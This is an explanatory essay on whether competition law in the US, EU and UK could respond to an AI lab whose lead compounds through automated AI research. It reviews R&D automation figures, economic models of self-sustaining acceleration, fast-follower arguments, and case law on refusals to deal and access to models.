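# Whether competition law can respond to a lead compounded by automated AI research

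## What is a lead compounded by automated AI research, and would it last?

Competition law, called antitrust in the United States, is meant to keep powerful firms exposed to rivals. Most of it deals with what firms do to one another, such as buying another company, agreeing not to compete, or shutting out a weaker rival. These rules are a poor fit for an AI lab (a company that trains the most capable AI systems) whose own systems do much of its research, because it might pull far ahead of other labs without doing any of these things.

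In automated AI research, AI systems do most of the work of improving AI systems. If a better model speeds up the research that produces the next one, a lab's lead can compound, meaning that being ahead helps the lab get further ahead. The leader is the lab with the most capable systems at a given time, and a follower is any lab behind it. What competition law could do about a compounding lead depends partly on the law and partly on whether such a lead would appear and last long enough to come before a court.

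### How the loop works

A lab improves its models by trying changes to how it trains them. Somebody proposes a change, writes the code, runs an experiment, looks for bugs and, if the result holds up, merges the change into the next big training run. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of the company's own work, a failure at any of these steps can hold up all the others.

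Much of this is programming and waiting for programs to finish, and current models are good at programming. If a lab hands those steps to its best model, the same staff can run more experiments each month and find more improvements, so the next model is stronger. That model writes better research code and needs less supervision, which makes the following round faster still.

Revenue also helps a lead compound. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that a firm with a better model earns more and can spend the extra on chips and data for the next one. They consider it self-evident that this is already happening.

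None of these steps requires a contract, a takeover, a threat or even customers for the model in question. Labs run internal models, which they use in their own work and do not sell or release, and a lab could keep its best research system internal for as long as it could afford to. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026), a think-tank post from the Foundation for American Innovation, forecasts that the automation of AI research will happen "almost entirely behind closed doors".

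### How far the labs say it has gone

In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its R&D Automation Index, a first attempt at measuring how much of its AI research and development is automated. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The scale runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Leads" means level AL4, where the model completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above. At AL3, AI does large chunks of the work under close direction. In August, about 30,000 agents (copies of a model working through tasks on their own) were running at any one time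 on Anthropic's most-used internal platform.

No part of the work reached AL5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes AL5 as the level at which a system finds a problem, decides what to do about it, and builds, tests and deploys a solution, all without a person.

Anthropic's staff compiled the index, which the company calls a prototype, from internal records such as Slack messages, so the figure depends on how the raters divided the work into tasks and weighted them. Ghaffary notes in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to bring in outside evaluators, which would help. Moderate rating errors would not erase a rise from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent in six months. But the index measures the share of work Claude does, and a lab could hand over a quarter of its tasks to AI and move only a little faster.

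OpenAI made a parallel claim on 6 September, saying it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, whereas before June the agents' total running time had been below the humans'. That ratio measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace, as eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* also cautions. Over the previous six months, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully had needed at least one human intervention. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. OpenAI expects the overall pace of research to lag behind these measures.

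Under Amdahl's law, when one part of a process speeds up, the slowest remaining part sets the pace. Claude writes about 80 per cent of Anthropic's code, and the people reviewing that code have become the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic expects efficiency gains to continue while people keep control of the direction. It thinks a stall is unlikely because no curve has flattened yet, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. Outsiders have little to check this self-assessment against, and a competition authority would start from the same position. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* concedes that public benchmarks cannot show how far AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring this requires evidence from inside the labs.

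### Whether the loop can sustain itself

A loop can exist and still fizzle out, because research gets harder as the easy ideas go. Cunningham and colleagues ask when it would not fizzle. They define self-sustaining acceleration as progress in AI capabilities that keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or training compute (the processing power that goes into training a model). Their working quantity is the elasticity, the percentage change in an output that follows from a 1 per cent change in an input. In the version of the model that they fit to data, acceleration sustains itself when

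*return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1*

Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the compute a lab needs to reach a given level of capability, so when efficiency doubles, the lab needs half the compute.

They estimate the return to research by dividing the growth of algorithmic efficiency by the growth of research effort. Each has roughly tripled every year, so the ratio is about 1. They estimate the response of capability to efficiency with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The slope of that score against training compute gives about 6.5. The middle term, the response of research productivity to capability, must then exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra point on the index has to make research and development at least 15 per cent more productive.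 Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if the switch had raised its research productivity by at least 15 per cent.

Nobody has measured that middle term directly, so the authors approximate it. Opus 4.8 stands 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when studies had not conclusively shown that AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic engineers have since reported a fourfold gain from using Claude. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, compounded, and the authors think fourfold is very likely too high. So the loop falls short of the bar, though they believe the return is rising and do not rule out that it will reach the bar soon.

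The margin is thinner than it looks from those two numbers. One of the estimates of efficiency growth cited in the paper is tenfold a year. Using that instead of threefold, with everything else unchanged, lowers the bar to about 7 per cent, which the loop already clears. Using 2.5-fold, an estimate for the early "pretraining" stage at the largest scale, raises the bar to about 18 per cent. The evidence on productivity suggests the loop is further from the bar. A survey by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times among technical workers, which over 16 points would be only 2 to 4 per cent per point. "Not yet" looks like the best reading, but it rests on a calculation that the paper calls very rough, and changing one input can reverse it.

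The model assumes that human researchers, AI agents and experimental compute can be combined into one quantity of "effort", and that better algorithms and more training compute are interchangeable. Some evidence contradicts the second assumption: algorithmic progress has so far come faster for very large training runs than for small ones. If algorithmic progress depends on scale in this way, better ideas alone would eventually stop producing gains until a lab also had more chips. A shortage of data or human judgement could limit progress too. The paper also considers it likely that AI will speed up some parts of model-building far more than others, which would produce spurts that stall at the next bottleneck. In the near term, it considers an acceleration confined to narrow, easily checked abilities, such as optimising code, more probable than a broad one. A leader might then pull far ahead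 in research while its products improved at an ordinary pace.

If two labs have the same staff and compute and learn nothing from each other, a lab that starts six months behind will reach every point six months after the leader, indefinitely. Above the threshold, growth speeds up as capability rises, so six months brings more and more progress and the gap in capability widens. Below it, the gap shrinks because six months brings less and less progress, though the follower is still six months behind. Real labs do not have equal inputs. A leader that earns revenue from its better model and spends it on chips can extend its lead beyond six months, even without a self-sustaining loop. Cunningham and colleagues warn that in a real acceleration even small differences in technical skill could open large gaps in effective capability and power.

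### Whether followers would catch up

Real labs, unlike the two imaginary ones, learn a great deal from each other. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues on this basis that the industry is not heading for a monopoly. It responds to scholars who compare AI to the railways (enormous fixed costs, then cheap service) and to social media (more users bring more data, which brings more users).

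They accept that training the best model in the world is very expensive, but say that training one as good six months later is cheap. One reason is that methods keep improving. Epoch AI researchers estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of performance halves about every eight months. Another is that doubling a model's performance takes several orders of magnitude more compute, so a follower can come close to the frontier on a fraction of the leader's budget. Their main example is DeepSeek, a Chinese lab. OpenAI reported spending over $100 million to train GPT-4, the best language model of 2023; in late 2024 DeepSeek reported training its much stronger V3 for just over $5 million. V3 is an open-weight model, meaning anyone may download and run its trained parameters. The leader can therefore charge monopoly prices only for tasks that no open-weight model can yet do, and open-weight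 models keep catching up on those tasks.

They reject the data argument, noting that labs now improve models mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems with checkable answers. This requires good practice environments but hardly any user data. Prices also fit their account. OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens (the word fragments by which labs bill usage) for its o3 model in January 2025, and $1.25 for the more capable GPT-5 that August.

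So far, the record mostly suggests that leads do not last. In September 2023 GPT-4 had a clear technological lead over every other model. By November 2024, according to Korinek and Vipra's *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), 16 labs had passed the original GPT-4 on a popular leaderboard where people vote between anonymous answers, and xAI had entered the top three within 17 months of its founding. Korinek and Vipra still worried that economies of scale could tip the market, or that one breakthrough could put a lab far in front. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* has Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI within 25 rating points of one another in March 2026. Under the usual formula for such ratings, the 22-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI means that voters would prefer Anthropic's model about 53 times in 100.

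Open-weight models, though, have fallen further behind. According to Stanford HAI, the best closed model led the best open one by 0.5 per cent in August 2024 and by 3.3 per cent in March 2026, on a rating based on people's votes. The gap is still small, but its growth is some evidence against the fast-follower thesis. The rating is also a poor measure of who has the better research system.

All of this evidence concerns models on sale, and Goldstein and Salib confine their essay to that market. If a lab kept its advances to itself, diminishing returns to compute would still help followers, since they apply to every lab whether or not anyone publishes. The falling cost of training would help followers less, because it falls for everyone only when better methods get out. Critics object that DeepSeek's $5 million leaves out the research that found the cheap recipe. Goldstein and Salib reply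 that now the research exists, anyone may repeat it, but that is true because DeepSeek published it. If a leader's agents found improvements and the leader kept them secret, followers would have to find them again, and most of the money goes to finding them. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, final training runs took only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models several labs to show how sharing between them affects a lead. He gives each lab a reproduction number, like that of an epidemic. Above 1, a small gain in research ability produces a larger one in the next round. In his closed scenario, the leader is exactly at 1, the others are below it and little passes between them, and their capabilities diverge over successive cycles. In his open scenario, no lab reaches 1 alone, but they share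 so much that the group as a whole amplifies its gains. The open group also reaches both of his capability milestones sooner than any closed lab, with a fifth less research effort. He chose the numbers to illustrate mechanisms, not to make forecasts. Still, they suggest that secrecy can slow a lab down, because a lab that shares nothing may also receive little.

Secrets also leak. Burtsev lists the channels: labs watch their competitors, reuse the same software, hire from the same pool of people, and sometimes use the same models. If the leader sells its best research model, followers can use it for their own research, but if it holds the model back, it gives up income that would have paid for the next round of research. It could sell a weaker version and keep the strong one, and then the lead that matters is the gap between its internal model and the best one a follower can buy or download.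 A durable lead depends mainly on how large that gap gets and how long a lab can afford it, and nobody outside the labs has good figures for either.

Goldstein and Salib argue that even if they are wrong and market power does appear, governments should do "nothing, at least for now". They say some monopoly profit rewards invention, drawing on the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who found that innovation peaks when firms face enough competition to push them but not so much that they cannot profit. They think regulating a lab like a water company would be the worst response, because even leading experts disagree about which research will pay off, and the only way to find out is to let many firms place large bets. Their advice depends on followers catching up quickly, which keeps the monopoly profit temporary. If a lab's internal research prevented that, the advice would lose its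 main support. It would still be hard to predict which research will pay off, for enforcers as much as for anyone else.

### What competition law works with

The central concept is the lasting ability to raise prices, lower quality or exclude rivals without losing the market, which is called monopoly power in American courts and dominance in the European Union and the United Kingdom. Enforcers usually begin by deciding which products compete with one another, a step called market definition, so that they can calculate market shares. An internal model that nobody can buy is hard to fit into this process.

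A firm can come to dominate a market by buying other firms, excluding rivals or growing. Under merger control, officials review acquisitions and similar deals, usually before they close. Excluding rivals means keeping them out by some means other than offering something better, such as contracts that forbid customers to deal with anyone else. American lawyers call this exclusionary conduct and challenge it under section 2 of the Sherman Act of 1890. European and British lawyers call it abuse and challenge it under Article 102 of the EU's main treaty and the UK's Competition Act 1998. Separate rules cover agreements between competitors. Courts generally leave alone a firm that grows by winning customers with a better product, and a compounding lead is, on its face, this kind of growth.

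In the United States, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission both enforce competition law, state attorneys general and injured companies can also sue, and judges decide most of the big cases. The European Commission both investigates and decides cases, subject to review by the EU's courts, while national authorities apply the same rules in their own countries. In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority enforces competition law.

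Enforcers that win a case can seek or impose several remedies. The mildest is an order to stop the offending conduct, which in Europe often comes with a fine. An access remedy requires the firm to supply rivals with something it holds, such as data, technology or a service. Structural separation splits the firm, or forces it to sell or wall off a part. Authorities and courts can also issue temporary orders, called interim measures, before they decide a case. Some legal systems also allow no-fault intervention, in which an authority imposes remedies because of a market's condition or a firm's position, without having to show that anyone broke the law.

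## Is it unlawful to become dominant by doing better research?

Becoming dominant by doing better research is not unlawful by itself. Section 2 of the Sherman Act applies to anyone who "shall monopolize" any part of American trade, and judges read "monopolize" to mean more than ending up with a monopoly. The Supreme Court set out the standard test in 1966 in a case against Grinnell, which had gained most of the American market for monitored burglar and fire alarms by acquiring other companies. A firm breaks section 2 if it has monopoly power and wilfully acquired or kept that power, rather than growing through "a superior product, business acumen, or historic accident".

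Courts do not treat the wish to win as an offence, even when a lab automates its research in order to pull ahead. In Trinko (2004), a dispute over how far a telephone company had to help its rivals, the Supreme Court held that monopoly power is lawful unless it is accompanied by anticompetitive conduct. Justice Scalia explained that the chance to charge monopoly prices, "at least for a short period", encourages people to take the risks that produce innovation.

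A compounding lead might make that period long. Scalia's phrase does not help an enforcer much, because the Court did not turn it into a time limit. American courts do not hold that a lawfully won monopoly becomes unlawful by lasting too long.

### Building capacity ahead of demand

The best American authority against a firm that simply keeps growing is Alcoa (1945). The company had for decades been the only American producer of new aluminium. An appeals court decided the case because the Supreme Court did not have enough eligible justices. Judge Learned Hand accepted that a monopoly might be "thrust upon" a firm that outlasted its rivals through skill and hard work, and wrote that such a winner "must not be turned upon when he wins".

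He then ruled against Alcoa. Nothing had compelled it to keep "doubling and redoubling its capacity" before others entered the field, and he could think of no more effective exclusion than to meet every newcomer with new capacity already in place. (How he calculated Alcoa's share of the market is a separate argument.)

Read literally, Hand's description fits a lab that orders data centres years before it has the customers to fill them. A follower that raised money for a large training run would find that the leader already had a larger one under way, with experienced staff and a better model to help them.

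Later decision-makers have mostly not followed him. In 1979 the same appeals court wrote that a lawful monopolist may take advantage of economies of scale by building "a large and efficient factory". A year later the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) dismissed its own staff's complaint against du Pont, which had found a cheaper way to make titanium dioxide, a white pigment. Du Pont planned to build enough plant to capture the growth in demand and refused to license the process to its competitors. The Commission thought this a reasonable use of a better technology, noting that du Pont had not built more plant than it could use, priced below cost, lied about its plans or locked in its customers.

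Du Pont resembles a leading lab more than Alcoa does, because it grew through better research and kept the results to itself. The case also suggests that an enforcer would need to find that a lab bought computing power to keep it from rivals, not to use it. That would be hard to show, because final training runs seem to take up only a small part of a lab's research compute, and a lab with thousands of AI agents proposing experiments can plausibly claim a use for the rest of the chips it buys. Contracts that stop a chip supplier from serving anyone else would be different, because the harm would come from the contract.

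### Research kept inside the firm

Berkey Photo v. Eastman Kodak, the 1979 decision with the remark about factories, is the closest precedent for an internal model. Kodak sold most of the film in the United States and also made cameras. In 1972 it launched a pocket camera with a new film in a new cartridge. Berkey, a smaller camera maker, could not design a camera for the cartridge until it knew the cartridge's design. It argued that a firm with Kodak's power over film should have told rival camera makers about the cartridge in advance.

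A jury agreed, but the appeals court overturned the verdict. The judges reasoned that if powerful firms had to share the benefits of their research, they would have much less reason to do it. They also saw no workable way to define the duty. A company would have to guess how much detail to disclose and how far a project had to progress before disclosure, and a wrong guess could lead to large damages at trial years later. As for Kodak's film and camera divisions helping each other, the court held that a firm does not break the law merely because one department gains from its association with another that has a monopoly.

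Most of the reasoning about Kodak would also apply to a leading AI lab. If the lab dominated the market for coding models and used a stronger internal model to design its next one, one department would be helping another. A duty to disclose would be even harder to define than it was for Kodak, because a lab running many small experiments would have to decide every week which results it owed its rivals.

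The court's reasoning about lead time applies poorly to a lab that never sells its best research model. The court held that the first firm to design a new camera format, even a monopolist, "has a right to the lead time" that follows from its success. Kodak's lead time began to run out the day the camera went on sale, because anyone could then buy one and take it apart. Followers can't do that with an unsold model, though they could learn something from the products the lab does sell. The court left some room for exceptions, writing only that withholding advance knowledge is "ordinarily" valid competition. But an enforcer who relied on that word to challenge a secret model would be asking for a duty that the Berkey judges said no court had ever imposed. The judges were less lenient about Kodak's secrecy agreements with makers of flash devices, because a different section of the Act covers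 agreements between companies.

### Europe and Britain

Article 102 forbids the *abuse* of a dominant position, and neither holding nor reaching one is an abuse. In Post Danmark (2012), the EU's Court of Justice confirmed that a firm may become dominant on its own merits. It added that competition on the merits can, by definition, drive less efficient rivals out of the market.

European law is narrower than American law for firms that are not yet dominant. Section 2 covers a firm that uses exclusionary conduct to try to acquire a monopoly, even if the attempt fails. Article 102 applies only to a firm that is already dominant, so a lab that is still becoming dominant would mainly have to comply with the rules on mergers and agreements.

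European law is stricter than American law once a firm is dominant. In Michelin (1983) the Court of Justice held that a dominant firm has a "special responsibility" not to let its conduct impair genuine competition. Behaviour that would be harmless from a small company can therefore be an abuse. The EU treaty also lists unfair prices as a form of abuse, whereas in America a lawful monopolist may charge what it likes. Britain's Competition Act 1998 uses nearly the same wording as the treaty.

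Nothing in those judgments extends a dominant firm's special responsibility to a duty to slow down. The treaty lists limiting technical development to the prejudice of consumers as an example of abuse, so a leader that held back its research would be closer to that abuse than one that hurried. A European authority would have to find that the leader did something to its rivals or customers beyond improving faster than its rivals.

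### Section 5 of the FTC Act

In the US, Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair methods of competition", and only the FTC can enforce it. The ban covers more than the Sherman Act and the Clayton Act (the main merger statute), as the FTC (2021) stressed when it withdrew a 2015 policy that had limited its use of the section.

In 2022, under its chair Lina Khan, the FTC issued a much broader policy. Heather, who runs antitrust policy at the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, complains that it let the agency call routine conduct unfair without showing harm to consumers or intent to harm competition. But the FTC aimed the policy at companies that use unfair tactics "instead of competing on the merits", so a lab that won by research alone would fall outside it.

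The FTC's current policy on Section 5 is hard to determine. Stratmann (2025), in *Anticipating FTC's Shift On Unfair Competition Enforcement*, saw the agency "meaningfully shifting" how it reads and enforces the section. In April 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Section 5 of the FTC Act* (2026) still described the criteria as ambiguous and proposed a new approach. The FTC's *Statement of Regulatory Priorities (2026)* (2026) restates in general terms the duty to root out unfair methods of competition.

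Past cases suggest that section 5 of the FTC Act would be hard to use against a research lead. The FTC brought the du Pont pigment case under section 5, and du Pont won. In 1984 an appeals court threw out an FTC order under the section against makers of a petrol additive, because it saw no collusion and no sign of oppressive conduct. The section gives the FTC some latitude over what counts as an unfair method of competition, but the agency still has to identify a specific method.

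### A leader that needs no exclusion

Crane (2024), a law professor at the University of Michigan, thinks this gap could eventually extend to all of competition law. In *Antitrust After the Coming Wave*, he argues that competition law assumes monopoly is avoidable and that courts can police what firms do, and he expects AI to undermine both assumptions. An AI system with more users gathers more data, improves and attracts more users, and he finds it hard to see where growth would stop being an advantage. He also expects skill at one task to transfer to others, so that a system built to write insurance might learn to prevent fires, then to build houses, then cars. A firm that grew like this would outperform its competitors without excluding them, so it would have done nothing that section 2 prohibits.

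Crane says an order to stop would be like "telling an elephant to stop growing". He also thinks it would sacrifice too much. In Alcoa, Hand wrote that Congress wanted industry organised in small units "in spite of possible cost", and the Supreme Court later endorsed the passage. Crane argues that voters support this preference less as they have to give up more for it. He says the United States could break up Standard Oil and AT&T without losing much because the advantages of size ran out fairly early in those industries. If they do not run out in AI, breaking up the leader could mean giving up new medicines and much cheaper goods, and he thinks voters would refuse.

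Crane calls all of this speculative. He says returns to scale may flatten, which would leave room for several competing systems, and he notes that limited computing power is slowing the spread of AI into new fields. He expects competition law to last another generation or more, with merger control the last part to remain useful.

People have predicted inevitable monopoly before, as Crane acknowledges. Many economists around 1900 believed that industries with heavy fixed costs must end in monopoly or a cartel. The Supreme Court rejected the argument in cases about railways and iron pipe between 1897 and 1899, and later economists overturned much of the theory behind it. Similar arguments returned in the mid-twentieth century and failed again. Crane answers that AI's efficiency curve will have a different shape, but he admits that nobody knows the shape yet.

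Leads among AI models on sale have been short so far, which counts against his argument. His mechanism also relies heavily on user data, which Goldstein and Salib think now matters little. Automated research would be a better mechanism because it needs no users, though the loop in which AI speeds up AI research probably does not sustain itself yet.

### Google's appeal

Crane's example of a self-reinforcing lead is Google's search engine, which Bing has never caught despite Microsoft's money. The federal appeals court in Washington has scheduled argument for January in a case about that lead (Perlman 2026, *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*). The case is awkward for Crane because a judge found that Google had been excluding its rivals.

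The trial judge ruled that Google had unlawfully kept its monopoly by paying to be the default search engine in browsers and on phones. According to the Justice Department's brief (2026), the payments came to more than $26 billion a year, and the Android and browser deals together closed off about half the market. The judge described a loop much like the one in AI research. More searches give an engine more data to improve its results, better results bring in more users and advertisers, and the extra revenue pays for more default positions. Rivals shut out of those positions could not get the data they needed to improve.

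Google (2026) replies that it won "fair and square". Apple's executives thought Bing was worse. Microsoft offered Apple all the search advertising revenue from a Bing default, but Apple still expected to earn less because users would have left for Google. Echoing Hand, Google calls this the case of "a successful competitor being turned upon because it has won". In October, Google's lawyers stated a general rule, quoted in MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026): "Competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws."

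The Justice Department does not dispute that rule. Its brief cites the trial judge's statement that having a monopoly does not by itself violate section 2. The two sides disagree about a firm that has the better product and also signs restrictive contracts. Google argues that conduct is exclusionary only if it interferes with customers' ability to choose a better offer, and that nobody showed Apple or Mozilla would have picked someone else without the contracts. The Justice Department answers that this test would allow Google to destroy its competitors' servers and kidnap their best engineers, since customers would still be free to take the best offer left. It says it need only show that the contracts kept rivals from becoming good enough to be chosen. The American Antitrust Institute, an advocacy group, agrees and argues that Google's test has no basis in Supreme Court or D.C. Circuit precedent.

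If Google's test prevailed, it would greatly help an AI leader that signed exclusive deals with the largest buyers of AI services. A plaintiff would have to prove that those buyers would otherwise have chosen a follower, which would be harder the further ahead the leader was. Under the Justice Department's approach, a lead won lawfully would not excuse the deals. The department quotes a 2025 appeals ruling, also against Google, that a lawful monopolist "is not entitled to maintain and magnify" its network effects by anticompetitive means. Under this approach, a leader could let its advantage compound but could not use contracts to keep followers from the customers and revenue they need to build a loop of their own.

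The payments are also evidence about Crane's prediction that a firm with a self-reinforcing lead does not need to exclude rivals. If Google is right that it would have won anyway, it had such a lead. Yet it paid the $26 billion a year, and its own projections showed billions in lost revenue if it lost the default in Apple's browser. A firm that sure of its lead would have had little reason to pay so much to protect it. The lead also did not keep out newcomers of a different kind. Google tells the court that products like ChatGPT are succeeding "as wildly as any technology in human history", and the Justice Department calls them a potential threat to Google's dominance.

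Google's feedback loop ran through browsers and phones that other companies controlled, so Google had to make contracts with those companies, and enforcers could challenge the contracts. A loop that ran inside a lab, on the lab's own chips and internal model, would need far fewer contracts.

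## Which acts by a leading lab could break competition law?

A leading lab would need fewer contracts than Google did, but it would still need some. It sells models to companies that may become rivals, rents computing power from suppliers that other labs also use, and sets its own prices. A court could find any of these dealings unlawful without acting against the lead itself. Most of the legal tests apply only to a firm with monopoly power, dominance, or something close to it. Whether any lab has that much power is a separate question, and this section assumes for now that one does.

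American judges apply a different line of precedents to each kind of conduct. European authorities do too, but they also have new general guidance in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102 of the Treaty* (2026). Conduct breaks Article 102 if it departs from competition on the merits and is capable of excluding rivals, according to White & Case's *European Commission softens its presumption-based approach in its final guidelines*. The Commission does not have to prove that anyone was excluded, but Mondaq's *Adoption Of The Guidelines On Exclusionary Abuses Under Article 102 TFEU* notes that it does need specific and concrete evidence that exclusion could happen.

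### Keeping a model back, or cutting off a customer

American companies may usually choose their customers, so a powerful firm's refusal to supply or license a rival (a "refusal to deal") is rarely unlawful. The main exception is Aspen Skiing (1985). One company owned three of the four ski areas in Aspen, Colorado, and for years had sold a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth. It ended the arrangement, then refused to sell its rival any lift tickets and rejected vouchers it could have redeemed for cash. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the company because the jury could conclude that it had given up sales to damage a smaller competitor.

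Later courts have kept the exception narrow. The judge in an FTC case against Facebook reduced it to three conditions, which are listed in Slawson's *Monopolization in Generative AI Market*. The monopolist must have dealt with the rival before, voluntarily and presumably at a profit. It must still sell the product to similar customers. Ending the dealings must also have cost it short-term profit, and harm to competition must be the only conceivable reason for accepting that loss.

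A lab that has never sold its internal model does not meet the first two conditions. Trinko also weighs against making such a lab share its model. A telecoms statute required Verizon to lease parts of its network to competitors, and the Supreme Court refused to add an antitrust duty, partly because those parts had never been on sale to the public and existed only "deep within the bowels of Verizon". That description would also fit a model that runs only on a lab's own research platform.

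Selling the model and then withdrawing it is only slightly riskier than never selling it. In Novell v. Microsoft (2013), Novell, which had owned the word processor WordPerfect, sued because Microsoft had shared a feature of Windows 95 with outside software makers and then taken it back. Judge Neil Gorsuch, now on the Supreme Court, wrote for a federal appeals court that Microsoft's conduct was illegal only if it made no business sense apart from its harm to competition. Microsoft's conduct passed that test because the company expected to profit by helping its own office software. By that reasoning, a lab could cut off a rival coding tool to sell more of its own.

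A lab could also keep supplying the rival but charge it too much. In linkLine (2009), AT&T sold line access to internet providers and competed with them for households. The providers complained that the high wholesale price and the low retail price left them no margin. The Supreme Court held that a firm with no antitrust duty to supply a rival has no duty to supply it on the terms the rival prefers. Several labs similarly sell models to companies that make coding tools while selling coding tools of their own.

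OpenAI's dispute with Cursor shows how these rules would apply in practice. Cursor is a coding tool whose users choose among models from several labs. In August 2026 it became part of SpaceX, which also owns the AI lab xAI, so OpenAI's customer now belonged to a competitor. SpaceX's AI arm said it had already been "jointly training a model with Cursor" (Fortune, 2026). On 28 August OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor on 12 November, and it withheld future models, including Astra, in the meantime.

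OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) justifies the decision on the grounds that the company could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service, because Elon Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had broken them. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, replied that his company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure", as International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models* reports. He also said that OpenAI's models served only about 5 per cent of Cursor's traffic.

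An American court would probably have found for OpenAI even if OpenAI had been a monopolist. The case resembles Aspen Skiing in that the two companies had done business for nearly four years and OpenAI still sold to others. But OpenAI had a reason other than harming a competitor, and sworn testimony supported it.

European law starts from a similar position. In Bronner (1998), a small Austrian newspaper wanted to use a larger publisher's home-delivery network. The Court of Justice held that refusing was an abuse only if it was likely to eliminate all competition from the newspaper, had no objective justification, and concerned a service that the newspaper could not do without. To meet this last condition, called indispensability, the newspaper had to show that a second network would not be economically viable even for a publisher with a circulation like its rival's. Being too small to afford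 its own network was not enough. Applied to AI, a follower would have to show that a lab as large as the leader could not build its own research model. The claim would fail as long as several labs are building their own.

An EU court was more generous to rivals in the Microsoft case of 2007. It upheld an order that Microsoft give makers of server software the information their products needed to work smoothly with Windows. The court accepted that rivals could not remain viable competitors without the information, and that Microsoft's refusal held back technical development. But those rivals wanted to connect their own products to Windows, whereas a follower that asked for the leader's research model would be asking for the thing it competes with.

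The Court of Justice narrowed the Bronner test in Android Auto (2025). Google's Android Auto puts smartphone apps on a car's screen. Enel, an Italian energy company, asked Google to make it work with an app that finds charging stations, and Google refused. Italy's competition authority fined Google more than €102 million. Enel's app could operate without Android Auto, so Google would have won under Bronner. The Court held that Bronner does not apply when a dominant firm developed a platform "with a view to enabling third-party undertakings to use it". Refusing access to such a platform can be an abuse even if access would only make the rival's product more attractive, according to the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-233/23* (2025).

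The Court draws this distinction because the strict Bronner test protects a firm that built something for its own use. Another judgment, which Network Law Review's *Competition Stories* quotes, describes this as infrastructure "developed for the needs of its own business by means of its own investments". Forcing such a firm to share would change its business and weaken the reason to invest. A firm that already lets some outsiders in would be less affected, because admitting one more does not fundamentally change its economic model, as Skadden's *CJEU Ruling Supports Third-Party Access to Dominant Digital Platforms* (2025) explains.

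An internal model falls on the protected side of this line because a lab built it with its own money for its own researchers. A follower seeking access would need to meet the Bronner conditions. A public interface, through which any paying developer can send requests to a model, looks much more like Android Auto. A dominant lab that excluded one developer from it would have to justify the exclusion even if the developer could manage without it. The analogy is imperfect because the Court was writing about making a platform work with an app, and a lab might argue that selling a model's answers is ordinary supply. The Court also has not dealt with a lab that sells one version of a model and keeps a stronger one. A follower would argue that the two versions are a single asset that the lab had opened to outsiders, while the lab would argue that they are separate assets.

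The distinction may also encourage secrecy. A dominant lab that sells its best research model takes on duties towards the companies that come to rely on it, which it would avoid by keeping the model internal. Lost revenue probably matters more to a lab than legal risk does, but for a lab that can already afford to forgo the revenue, the legal risk is a further reason to withhold the model.

Cursor would have had a better case in Europe than in America, though not a strong one. OpenAI had opened its interface to outsiders, and under Android Auto Cursor's continued growth would not defeat its claim. But the cut-off also had to be capable of harming competition. That seems unlikely, since 5 per cent of the traffic was at stake and access was still possible through Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds. Anthropic also promised Cursor more capacity for Claude models the same day, according to AI Central's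 *Access Revoked*. European law also treats price squeezes like AT&T's differently. In TeliaSonera (2011), a case about Swedish broadband, the Court of Justice held that such pricing can be an abuse even if rivals could do without the wholesale product.

The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI kept supplying Cursor past the deadline and signed a new agreement with SpaceX on 2 December. The agreement includes Astra and stronger protections for OpenAI's models and their outputs. Neither company has explained the change. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* repeats a guess by the news site TechCrunch that OpenAI wanted the revenue before listing its shares. If so, the commercial cost of refusing a popular customer helped Cursor more than competition law was likely to.

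### Terms that forbid building competing models

Labs forbid customers from using their models to build competing ones. Anthropic's commercial terms contain such a ban, and OpenAI says its terms resemble xAI's. The main target is distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on a better model's answers to gain some of its ability cheaply. Musk's admission was about distillation, which he called an industry standard, according to AI Central.

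Such terms affect how long a lead lasts, because followers catch up partly by learning from the leader's products. They can also restrict much more than distillation. In August 2025 Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access to Claude after finding that OpenAI staff had used it for internal benchmarking before a big launch. Comparing a rival's product with one's own is a normal part of competing. A ban on building "competing" systems, read literally, could also stop a follower from using the leader's model to write its research code. The follower could then automate its research only if it had a good enough model of its own.

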